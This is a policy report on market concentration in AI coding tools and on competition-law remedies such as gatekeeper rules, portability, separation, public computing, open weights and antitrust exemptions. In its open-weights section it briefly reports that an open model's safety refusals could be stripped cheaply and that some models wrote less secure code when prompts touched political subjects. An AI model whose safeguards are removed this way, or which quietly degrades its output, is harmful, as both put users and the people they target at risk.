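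Cursor had 76 days' notice, at least fifteen times as much as Windsurf had. According to Beam AI, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said he was negotiating and that the cut-off would affect 5 per cent of traffic. Customers who depended on that 5 per cent had fewer options. According to Cursor documentation cited in Pipeline Mag's *OpenAI Cutting Off Cursor Shows Who Really Owns Your Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated article, programmers can connect their own OpenAI accounts for chat but not for automatic code completion. European law is also little help. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, points out that Europe's switching rules protect customers who leave a provider but not those whose provider cuts them off.

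Anthropic did the opposite and added computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. IDC (2026), a market research firm, thinks Anthropic may have wanted to protect its access to SpaceX's computers. State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026) makes a similar argument. If they are right, Cursor's best protection is that its owner, SpaceX, rents computers to Anthropic, and a small toolmaker has no comparable protection.

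Both toolmakers had already been competing with their suppliers' own agents, but each lost access only when a rival of its supplier was buying it. These cases are therefore good evidence that a developer will cut off a tool that a rival is buying, but weaker evidence that it will cut off a tool just for competing.

### From rented models to open weights

Toolmakers have responded by adapting open-weight models. In October 2025 Cognition released SWE-1.5, a coding model for Windsurf that it had trained on top of an unnamed open model. Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 and, after users spotted references to Kimi, confirmed that the model was based on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that, according to a Cursor executive, only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone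 into the base model.

Composer 2.5 followed in May, built on the same base. *Model Drop* gives its standard price as $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, so the month's work that cost $75 with Claude would cost $7.50. On a set of programming problems in several languages, it scored 79.8 per cent, against 80.5 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 77.8 for GPT-5.5. On a test of command-line work, it scored 69.3 per cent, almost level with Claude but more than 13 points behind GPT-5.5. Newer models have since replaced both rivals. At the time, a customer could have moved work like the programming problems to Composer with almost no loss in performance, but OpenAI still had some leverage over customers who needed command-line work.

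The market for open models is also concentrated. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), another report of Menlo's figures, says that 61 per cent of American businesses' spending on open models goes to Kimi, 15 per cent to DeepSeek, 11 per cent to GLM, 7 per cent to Meta's Llama and 3 per cent to Qwen. Those shares give an HHI of at least 4,120. Cursor can keep its copy of Kimi, but it depends on Moonshot or another developer for a better base model. Relying on Chinese models also carries a political risk, because the Republican chairs of two House committees want to restrict them.

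Cursor may not need Moonshot for much longer. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor is training new models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware. This will also make Cursor less dependent on Anthropic and OpenAI, but it will depend on SpaceX instead, and it can hardly refuse SpaceX's terms now that SpaceX owns it.

### The three tests

Agency is mostly dispersed, because coding agents work in a very large number of separate sessions, each on one project and with the permissions the programmer has given it. The main weakness is supervision. In a sample of 268 agent-written pull requests that established projects had accepted, Amplifying found that a human other than the author had reviewed only 44 per cent. A flaw in a popular model could therefore get into many projects before anyone noticed, without any coordination between the agents. This assessment would change if logs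 contained evidence that agents working for unrelated companies were passing each other instructions or pursuing a common goal.

Ownership is concentrated. Anthropic and OpenAI take about 70 per cent of the spending, and SpaceX perhaps another 12. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public spreads its income more widely, but its founders keep control through their special shares. This conclusion could prove wrong if revenue accounts showed that independent toolmakers received more than half of what businesses spend. Part of this should become easier to check now that Anthropic has to publish its accounts.

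One programmer or small company can decline a coding tool's terms fairly easily, because the code stays in ordinary files that several other tools can read, and its tests show quickly whether a new tool works. Developers' use of these tools also changes fast. Between January and the survey in May to July, the share of developers using Codex rose from 3 to 16 per cent and the share using Cursor fell from 18 to 12, although some Codex users may have added it to another tool rather than switched. Rojas, however, expects switching to be harder once a team has built its tests and review process around one model.

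Customers as a group are in a weaker position. If Anthropic withdrew, between 50 and 80 per cent of the work, measured by spending, would stop on the first day. Tools that offer several models could recover quickly. But Claude Code's customers alone account for half of the spending, so the remaining suppliers would have to roughly double their output to serve them, and they are unlikely to have enough spare machines.

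Toolmakers differ more than any other group in their power to refuse a supplier's terms. Cursor could lose OpenAI with little damage because it had its own model, another large supplier and a very rich owner. A new toolmaker that runs only on Claude has none of these and would probably have to accept almost any terms. So the power to refuse is fairly dispersed among individual customers and concentrated among toolmakers. If Anthropic raised Claude Code's price by 20 per cent without improving it, and nearly all customers were still paying three months later, that would show that customers have much less power than the number of rival tools suggests. The conclusion about toolmakers would be wrong if several small ones replaced their main model within their notice period and kept most of their customers.

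### Other markets

Most buyers can't test an AI service as easily as programmers can. A hospital that changes its note-taking service has no automatic test for whether the new notes are right, and a personnel department may keep twenty years of records in one supplier's format. Such buyers should find it harder to refuse a supplier's terms, and the spending data are consistent with that. According to SaaStr, ServiceNow, whose software many IT departments already use, has 91 per cent of AI spending in IT, and Workday has 68 per cent in human resources. Those shares alone put the HHI, a measure of market concentration, at no less than 8,280 in IT and 4,620 in human resources.

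Even within coding, it matters who buys the tool. *Claude Code overtakes Copilot* reports a survey in which 75 per cent of respondents at small start-ups used Claude Code, while Copilot was the more likely choice at companies with more than 10,000 employees, at 56 per cent. It attributes this to slow purchasing, existing GitHub contracts and IT departments' preference for Microsoft. The survey's origin is unclear, so the exact figures may be unreliable, but a programmer whose employer chooses the tool has less power to refuse it than one who can install another the same day.

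The conflict between toolmakers and model developers may be milder outside coding, which is the market the labs have entered most successfully with their own products. In human resources, Workday has its customers' records and could probably change the model behind its software without most of them noticing, so the power may lie with the application's owner rather than with a model developer. Newcomers can still do well in some of these other markets, as Sierra and Decagon have in customer service. The layer that customers would struggle to leave is mainly the model in coding but may be the database in human resources, so an assessor has to identify it separately for each market.

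## Choosing competition rules that keep the market open

A small toolmaker whose product runs only on Claude has to accept almost any terms Anthropic offers, but a government can limit those terms. Several rules in competition law might help, and each addresses a different problem. Blocking the purchase of a start-up, for example, doesn't help a user who can't move two years of saved preferences to another assistant.

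| What goes wrong | Rule that addresses it |
|---|---|
| A possible rival disappears into a larger company | Merger and partnership review |
| Contracts or defaults close off the route to customers | Limits on exclusive contracts and defaults |
| A supplier refuses its competitors, or gives them worse terms | A duty to deal on equal terms |
| Customers have one supplier and little prospect of another | Common-carrier rules |
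| A supplier undercuts the companies that buy from it | Separation of the two businesses |
| Rival products can't connect to a system they need | Interoperability |
| Users would lose their records by leaving | Portability of data and memory |

### Where the law stands in December 2026

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets duties for "gatekeepers", large platforms that many businesses need in order to reach customers. The duties first took effect in March 2024. By April 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the act, had designated seven companies for 23 services, according to its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). None of the 23 was an AI assistant or a cloud computing service. The act has a category for virtual assistants, and the Commission is considering whether some AI services belong in it.

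The Commission has already designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which is mainly about harmful content and other risks. The resulting duties start in January 2027. Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT's DSA designation means for OpenAI and the EU* argues that this makes a gatekeeper designation more plausible, because the DMA also covers search engines.

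Regulation of cloud computing is further along. In June the Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should be designated as gatekeepers, although neither meets the act's numerical thresholds. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) lists high switching costs among the reasons and says that AI tools and partnerships now often decide which cloud a customer buys. In October, Stan's *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (2026) reported that the final decisions were in draft. A designated company has six months to comply, so even a November decision would change little before May 2027.

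The United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a firm "strategic market status" in an activity where it has substantial and entrenched power, then set conduct requirements for that firm alone. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google in general search, including its AI-written answers but not the Gemini assistant. It designated Apple and Google in mobile platforms the same month. In July, a CMA inquiry had recommended that the authority consider the same status for Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing.

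The United States has no equivalent law, so its agencies usually have to sue and prove that a company harmed competition. Press reports say the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened a broad investigation of Microsoft, including its cloud and AI businesses, in late 2024. In January 2025, the FTC published a staff report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. One proposed exemption would loosen antitrust law by letting developers coordinate a slowdown.

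### Mergers, exclusive contracts and defaults

Merger review lets an authority block a purchase, or attach conditions to it, while there is still a rival to protect. In December 2021 the FTC sued to stop Nvidia buying Arm, which licenses processor designs to much of the industry, and Nvidia gave up two months later. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have since used Arm's designs in processors for their own data centres, without having to rely on Nvidia's willingness to license them. Nvidia might have kept licensing the designs if it had bought Arm, so this is only moderate evidence that review works.

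Merger review tends to fail when a deal doesn't look like a purchase. In 2024 the CMA decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff counted as a merger, then cleared it because it thought Inflection was a weak competitor. In March 2025 it found that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, because Microsoft had influenced OpenAI since 2019 but hadn't gained control of it. Loans, leases and purchases of computing can make one company more and more dependent on another without the change of control that would trigger a review.

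Exclusive contracts can keep competitors from reaching customers, even without a merger. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had earlier found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, barred it from making exclusive distribution contracts for its search engine, Chrome or Gemini. He later limited its default agreements to one year. But Google may still pay to be the default, and it can usually outbid its rivals. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

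The EU's Digital Markets Act requires "choice screens", which ask people to pick a browser or search engine when they set up a device. According to the European Commission's review, makers of alternative browsers have reported a surge in use. But Google still handles about 90% of European searches, so many people who get a choice evidently pick the search engine they know.

Under the act, gatekeepers must also let businesses charge less elsewhere. Hotels can now undercut Booking.com on their own websites, and the European Commission's *DMA Review* says this has led to lower prices, though it gives no figure. The same rule would let the couriers in the earlier example charge $10 directly and $12.50 through the assistant. An operator might get round the rule by quietly recommending couriers less often if they charge less directly, so the rule works best alongside a check on rankings.

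### Making a company deal with its competitors

In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms to bar every general-purpose assistant except its own. The European Commission opened an investigation in December and warned Meta in February, and Meta readmitted rivals in March for a fee (Hausfeld, *Reaching tipping point*). Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said competitors could not sustain the fee (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). In June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, whichever comes first (European Commission, 2026).

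Meta said it would appeal. It objects that OpenAI and other very large companies can now get free use of a product that ordinary European businesses pay for. That is a reasonable complaint about OpenAI, but a fee OpenAI could afford might keep out a start-up. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the published decision also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them.

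The order came less than eight months after the ban, which is very fast for competition law. The dispute over the fee is typical of how duties to deal go wrong. The supplier grants access, but at a price that keeps most people out, so the authority has to judge prices as well.

Common-carrier rules require a company to serve everyone at reasonable prices and without unjust discrimination, as American railways and telephone companies had to. The best evidence for the approach is the growth of competition in long-distance calls after 1984, when local telephone companies had to connect every carrier equally. But these duties last only as long as they have support. The US communications regulator applied them to internet providers in 2015, dropped them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and a court struck them down in January 2025. Rules for AI models would also need exceptions for dangerous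 customers, and whoever applied the exceptions would regain some power to choose whom to serve.

A supplier under either duty still gains by favouring its own products. Separation reduces that incentive by putting the supply and product businesses under different managers with separate accounts, or by making the company sell one of them. In the earlier coding example, separate accounts alone would let a regulator check whether the developer's $60 tool would make money if it paid $75 for its model, as its competitors do.

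Britain tried a version of this with telephones. In 2006 BT put its local network into a division called Openreach, which had to treat BT's competitors as it treated BT. The number of lines on which rivals had installed their own equipment rose from a few hundred thousand to more than five million in about three years, although lower wholesale prices also contributed. BT still controlled Openreach's budget, and in 2017, after years of complaints, it agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company. American courts have been wary of going further, and Judge Mehta refused the government's request to make Google sell Chrome.

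### Connecting rival products and moving memory

A rival assistant may be allowed on a phone but still be unable to use the microphone. The European Commission's order on Android addresses this problem, and users should start to benefit in July 2027, according to its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). They will be able to wake a rival assistant by voice and have it book a taxi in another app. A second order requires Google to share anonymised search data from January 2027, including with chatbots that offer search, at a price set by a formula.

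*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, looked at voice activation, data about what the user is doing, and actions in other apps, and judged the April draft of the Android order substantive and well targeted. The final version is weaker. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) points out that letting Google certify rivals for some features returns discretion that the draft had taken away. Interoperability often fails in details like this, because the company that must open its system also knows best how to make connecting to it difficult.

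Earlier DMA duties have produced promising but small results. Developers have built apps that can set off an iPhone's alarm or send an emergency text when the phone is off, and a European start-up's BirdyChat can exchange messages with WhatsApp. These examples are good evidence that the duties can work technically, but much weaker evidence of how many people will move to the new services.

Portability has worked well for simple things. From 1993, American businesses could keep their toll-free numbers when they changed carriers, and the economist Brian Viard found that AT&T cut its prices in response. Under the DMA, more than 40 companies have built services on data that users bring from gatekeepers. But the Commission admits that users and small businesses often don't know about their portability rights.

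Moving an assistant's memory to a competitor is harder than moving a phone number. European privacy law lets people take the personal data they have provided, but generally not what a company has inferred from it. A traveller could export her past bookings but lose the assistant's conclusion that she avoids early flights. A new assistant might work that out again from the bookings, but only if it could read their format. A useful rule would therefore cover saved preferences, permissions and past instructions, and require a common format.

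### An assistant that favours its own travel service

Suppose one assistant handles 60 per cent of the hotel bookings that Europeans make through assistants, and its operator also owns a booking service. The assistant diverts 5 million bookings a year from rivals by favouring that service. The operator earns €20 on each diverted booking, or €100 million a year. Its total turnover is €50 billion.

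The closest real case is Google, which the European Commission fined €460 million in July 2026 for favouring its own services, including shopping, hotels and transport, in search results. The Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) also covers a second fine, over Google's app store. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* reports that the search fine was about 0.13 per cent of the parent company's turnover, for a breach that had lasted 28 months. The same percentage would cost our operator €65 million, while 28 months of favouring its own services would have earned it €233 million. The DMA allows a first fine of up to 10 per cent of turnover, or €5 billion here, so a fine could be large enough to deter, but it couldn't bring back a booking site that had already closed.

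The Commission also ordered Google to treat rivals equally. To do so, it had to establish that Google offered a distinct service, that others offered something similar, and that Google treated its own better. It didn't have to prove that anyone had suffered harm. Google can either give its rivals the same prominence or remove its own. For each day it does neither, it risks a penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover. The invented operator could be fined nearly €7 million a day, while favouring its own service earns it about €274,000 a day.

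Equal treatment may make a service less convenient for users. Engadget's *Google will 'degrade' Search in Europe to avoid EU fines* describes a planned results page with one specialised search engine at the top, two more below it, and then a row of hotels, airlines and restaurants without live prices. Google told PhocusWire that it was having to "strip away real-time search features Europeans love". The inconvenience is partly Google's choice, because it could have offered rivals the same features instead, but an authority should still take it into account.

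Equal treatment is also harder to define for an assistant, which may name only one hotel, so the duty would have to apply to how the assistant chooses. An authority could check this by repeating the earlier courier test with the booking services' names swapped.

Charging every site the same fee can also favor the operator's own site. Suppose the assistant's operator charges every booking site €10 a booking, and each site earns €15 on a room and has €8 in other costs. A rival loses €3. The operator's own site also loses €3 on paper, but the operator receives the €10 fee and comes out €7 ahead. The authority would have to limit the fee or separate the businesses.

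Portability would let a dissatisfied traveller leave without starting again. But the traveller can't see which bookings the assistant steered, so may have no reason to be dissatisfied. If 5 per cent of users left, the operator would lose only about €5 million a year of the €100 million.

Separating an assistant from its booking service would remove most of the owner's motive to favor that service, but it would be slow. The US government sued AT&T in 1974, and the company split in 1984. Even after a separation, the assistant's owner could still sell first place in its recommendations to the highest bidder, which might well be the former booking service.

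| Remedy | Speed | Cost | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | More than two years in Google's case | Mostly legal work | The preference, unless an order accompanies the fine |
| Equal-treatment duty | Under eight months for the WhatsApp interim order; over two years for Google | Continual testing, and perhaps a less convenient product | The motive to favour, and high fees charged to everyone |
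| Portability | Perhaps months, once there is a common format | Building secure transfers | The preference, for everyone who stays |
| Separation | Possibly a decade | The break-up itself, and the loss of useful integration | The assistant's power to sell first place |

An interim equal-treatment order with daily penalties looks like the best first step here, and portability is cheap enough to add. Separation makes more sense if the operator keeps finding new ways around the order. In December 2026, the Commission could apply the DMA's equal-treatment duty immediately only if the assistant was part of a service it had already designated. If the assistant was free-standing, the Commission would need a new designation or an ordinary competition case in which it had to show that the operator was dominant.

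### Acting early or late

The main objection to acting now is that nobody knows which companies will matter in five years. Rivals soon overtook GPT-4, and programmers have been quick to change coding tools. A rule written around today's assistants could freeze their design. If authorities extended it to newcomers, it could also burden them more than the present leaders, who already have lawyers and compliance staff. Choosing which companies to cover is also a problem. Microsoft complained to Reuters, in a report by Foo, that the EU's cloud cases ignore the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini. According to Agence Europe's *Cloud sector could soon be subject to strictest DMA obligations*, a Commission spokesman had said that Google was playing a less important role "for now".

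The reply is that authorities acted far too late on earlier platforms. The Commission found in 2018 that Google had been using its Android contracts since 2011 to protect its search engine. The EU's highest court dismissed Google's final appeal on 2 July 2026 and confirmed a €4.125 billion fine, according to Willkie's *CJEU upholds European Commission’s €4.1 billion fine on Google for anticompetitive practices* (2026). The judgment came 15 years after the conduct began, which is longer than most AI companies have existed and too late to help a rival that couldn't get onto phones in 2012.

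How likely the market is to close matters, but so does the cost of each mistake. Let p be the chance that a leader becomes entrenched without a rule, H the yearly harm the rule would then prevent, and C its yearly cost if it turns out to be unnecessary. Acting early is worthwhile when

pH > (1 − p)C

Intervention breaks even at a 25 per cent chance of entrenchment if the harm is three times the cost, and at 75 per cent if the cost is three times the harm. This comparison favours starting early with low-cost rules that an authority can withdraw, such as portability and interim access orders, and waiting for stronger evidence before breaking up a company.

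European rules have proved somewhat reversible. The Commission removed Facebook Marketplace from its list of gatekeeper services in April 2025, and the WhatsApp order has an end date. The sceptics' concern that rules freeze designs still applies to interoperability requirements, because companies build products around an interface and then resist changing it. The concern is a weaker argument against rules that forbid a company to exclude its rivals, because those rules don't require a particular design.

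### Control below the services

Even if the rules succeed completely and ten travel services compete on equal terms inside three assistants, all thirteen may run on the same two clouds. Either cloud's owner could then raise costs for many of them at once. It could do so without favouring any hotel or reading any customer's memory, so an authority that examined only the assistants would find nothing wrong.

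Designating Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds would cover part of this gap, and from January 2027 other EU rules will ban charges for switching cloud providers. But much of the DMA was written for platforms that connect businesses with consumers, and the Commission is separately investigating whether the act's duties suit cloud computing. Free switching also does little for a developer with years of non-cancellable contracts, or for one that finds every other cloud full. Rules can require a cloud provider to share its capacity fairly, but adding capacity takes investment, perhaps including public computing.

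The DMA's list of services doesn't include chips, so a European authority worried about how Nvidia allocates scarce processors would have to use merger review or ordinary competition law. Charging every cloud provider the same price wouldn't resolve the concern, because a provider that received its chips nine months before a rival would still win the customers.

A list of designated services can miss a lot, as Anthropic's suppliers show. Google supplies Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it. The DMA already covers Google's search engine and Android, but the EU's two cloud cases concern Amazon and Microsoft, not Google.

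## Building alternative suppliers and weighing the safety costs

Governments can also add suppliers, since requiring a full data centre to treat its customers equally doesn't create more capacity. They can pay for computers or models, support developers who publish their models' weights, divide their own purchases among several companies, or buy shares in AI companies. Some of these measures are very expensive, and some give more people access to powerful models, which may be dangerous.

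### Public computers and public models

In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion (roughly $23 billion) fund for up to five "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Anthropic would spend about that much on computing in a year at its second-quarter 2026 rate. If each chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, five sites would have the equivalent of 1.25 million H100s. OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million in December 2025. If its use grew 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have, it would be using nearly 11 million by December 2027.

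Other programmes are much smaller. In 2023 an American task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on computing for researchers, less than half of what Anthropic spent on computing in that one quarter. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, which give it about 0.3 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of that year.

Public computing spreads the ownership of machines and lets developers who get access refuse a cloud company's terms. But most of the machines still depend on the same few chip suppliers, and whoever allocates the time controls who gets access. Public machines might make it easier for customers to refuse a provider's terms if they also served as an emergency reserve. Customers can't all leave a failed provider unless there is spare capacity elsewhere, and cloud companies lose money on idle chips. A public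 data centre could run research that can wait, then lend its machines to hospitals and other essential users during a cut-off. Those users would need a model they were allowed to run there, probably an open-weight one.

Public models have even smaller budgets. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, to build open models for science. Anthropic spent about 27 times as much on computing for development that year. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters. They published its training data and methods as well as its weights, so another group with enough computing power could build a successor. Such models can protect users from price rises and losing access in work that doesn't need a frontier model, but they do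 little for a company whose customers expect the best coding agent.

### Open weights and the House report

Open weights disperse agency, since each organisation decides what its own copy does. They also disperse the power to refuse, but not ownership of the developer. Training costs can also be modest. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, at $5.6 million, excluding research, salaries and failed attempts.

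In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares these models with the cheap network equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold to American carriers, which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) lists among the main findings that Chinese models had 41 per cent of downloads on the leading site over the preceding year, and that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Airbnb uses adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day.

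The comparison with Huawei exaggerates how dependent these companies are. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most other uses almost immediately. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer, and no developer can switch off their copies. The companies depend on China mainly for future models. Those could become harder to get, because some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

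The security concern is stronger. Researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the instructions mentioned politically sensitive subjects. A company that owns its copy of such a model may not know that it behaves this way.

The chairs recommend an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The order affects the power to refuse, because a ban that came first would leave contractors with weaker open models or closed American ones, while a good American open model would give everyone another option. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) lists the choice between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones among the inquiry's concerns. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)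 reports that Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models.

Open weights also help criminals, wherever the developer is based. According to the House report, the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, refused roughly 95 per cent of harmful requests, but somebody with about $4,400 could cut that to between 3 and 6 per cent. An American developer reported in September that this model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. So withholding the American model gave defenders about five months before a comparable model was available.

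Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that attacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September. Some attackers used cheap open models, and others bought resold access to other companies' models. The agency thought the attacks were faster and cheaper rather than new in kind, and that ordinary good security would stop nearly all of them. The report is good evidence that open models already help attackers, but weaker evidence for restricting models already released, because attackers have copies and other ways to get AI. The case for caution is stronger for the next model, since a developer can delay publication but can't reverse it.

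Companies disagree about such limits, largely according to their commercial interests. Fox Business' *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter urging the government to avoid broad restrictions, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI did not. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from closed ones.

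### Buying from several companies

In July 2025 the US defence department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic earned $200 million in less than two days in the second quarter of 2026, so spreading government purchases among suppliers won't finance a frontier developer. Those purchases could make a large difference to a small firm that sells medical or translation services.

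A second supplier mainly strengthens the buyer's power to refuse. The hospital in the earlier example stood to lose $3 million if its supplier cut it off. If a tested spare costs $300,000 a year, it is worth buying once the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeds 10 per cent. A government might pay for a spare even when the chance is lower, because its citizens can't file their tax returns with another government. But much of the money would be wasted if both suppliers used the same model or cloud. Giving a second supplier access to sensitive records also adds another place from which they can leak.

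### Public shares in AI companies

Public equity means the state, or a fund acting for citizens, owns shares in AI companies. Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) calls government stakes in AI corporations "fundamentally unworkable". One obvious difficulty is that a government would regulate a company whose profits it shared.

A government already shares those profits through tax, though, so owning a stake makes an existing conflict somewhat worse. Suppose a decision by the American competition authorities cuts a company's profits by $1 billion. At a corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, the government loses $210 million. If it also owns a tenth of the company, it loses another $79 million, a tenth of the remaining $790 million.

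However, if $1 billion of profit moves from one American company to another, tax revenue stays about the same, while a stake in the first company loses value. Owning that stake would therefore give officials a reason, which taxation doesn't, to steer contracts or export licences towards the company. Equal stakes in all the leading companies would remove the favouritism, but the government would still gain if those companies competed less. The best solution is to put the shares in an independent fund whose managers neither regulate AI nor buy it. This seems workable as a way to share income.

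It's much less promising as a way to share power. In August 2025 the US government bought a stake of nearly 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It got no board seat and promised to vote with the board on most matters. Americans collectively own more of Intel, but that doesn't make any customer or citizen better able to refuse its terms. A fund that used its votes would have more influence, but the more it coordinated with the government, the more the conflict would return. Stakes in AI developers could also be expensive. A tenth of a company worth $1 trillion would cost $100 billion, more than four times the European gigafactory fund.

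### Gahntz's four futures

A public model could be invaluable or pointless, depending on which future scenario occurs. The first three columns of the table below describe Gahntz's four scenarios, and the last follows from the costs and limits of the measures above.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Where another supplier would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Clouds and chips, since there would already be plenty of models |
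| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Computing that several developers can share |
| Specialized Frontiers | General-purpose models largely are; specialist ones aren't | Low | Public data and models in fields such as medicine |
| Big AI | No | High | Few places at a price most governments could afford; regulated access and tested spares would matter more |

Gahntz argues that of the four futures, only Big AI would justify the present valuations of frontier labs. A government that buys shares at those prices is therefore betting on the future in which most other measures would be least effective. That could be sensible as insurance, but the government would probably have overpaid in the other three futures.

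He recommends planning for several futures and identifies measures that work in most of them: interoperability, easier switching between clouds, strategic public purchasing, and structural conditions on public AI spending. For instance, a government that subsidised a data centre could require it to reserve a tenth of its capacity for small developers. Computing suppliers do well in all four scenarios, so funding computing looks safer than funding one national model. But a gigafactory may not be much of an alternative if demand has outgrown it by the time it opens.

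### Whether more developers make AI safer

Suppose each leading developer has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year, whatever happens to the others. The chance of at least one accident that year is 1 per cent with one developer and 4.9 per cent with five. If competition makes all five hurry and doubles each one's risk, the chance rises to 9.6 per cent.

How much this matters depends on whether the damage stays with the developer's own customers. A faulty update at a sole supplier affects every customer. With five equal suppliers, it affects a fifth of them, and the other suppliers may be able to help. But if a model helps somebody make a dangerous virus, people who never used that model could die, and having five developers means there are about five chances of this happening. Adding suppliers therefore makes the worst outages smaller but may make the worst catastrophes more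 likely.

The sole developer could still be the more dangerous choice if its yearly risk exceeded 4.9 per cent. Its risk could be that high because it would have no rival with a better safety record, and because a regulator might not dare to suspend it when doing so would stop every service. With five suppliers, a regulator could suspend one and most services would keep running, provided the others had spare capacity.

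Vipra and Korinek described the dangers of both competition and dominance in 2023. Competition can push developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety research, while a dominant developer has more reason to take account of the harm its models might do. But a flaw in one widely used model can spread through the whole economy, and a dominant company may capture its regulators, so that they serve its interests. They suggested that the leading producers might need to be regulated like public utilities.

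Officials have tended to emphasise the benefits of competition. In March, Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, welcomed having "at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). In September, the EU's antitrust chief said that competition reduces risk, according to the headline of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. But five developers repeat the same fixed costs, and inspectors have to understand five companies instead of one.

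### The bid for an antitrust exemption

If rivalry makes developers hurry, they could agree to slow down together, but competition law makes such agreements legally risky. In July 2026 more than a thousand AI insiders sent a letter asking the US government for a way to slow development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes the main objections: China might not wait, the companies could simply stop, and large companies might be using safety to keep out rivals. The insiders admitted in their letter that no company or country would slow down alone.

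In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI then confirmed it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

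AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an exemption. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that this was his personal opinion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

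A slowdown by itself would help the leaders' rivals. If a small lab is six months behind and the leaders stop for three, the gap shrinks to three months. A slowdown would protect the leaders from competition only if it were combined with something else, such as rules that also held back newcomers, an understanding about prices, or the freedom to keep improving their internal models while delaying releases. Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable because he was objecting to that combination.

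The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help, and one mentioned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Just Security points out that official guidance often takes months, which is too slow when companies need to cooperate urgently. It also notes that the Frontier Model Forum, where several large developers already share safety information, has no start-up members. A better arrangement might combine quick guidance with meetings that a government official attends, published minutes, and places for smaller developers. It should also forbid any discussion of prices or customers, and expire unless the agencies renew it.

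### Whether safety laws protect the largest companies

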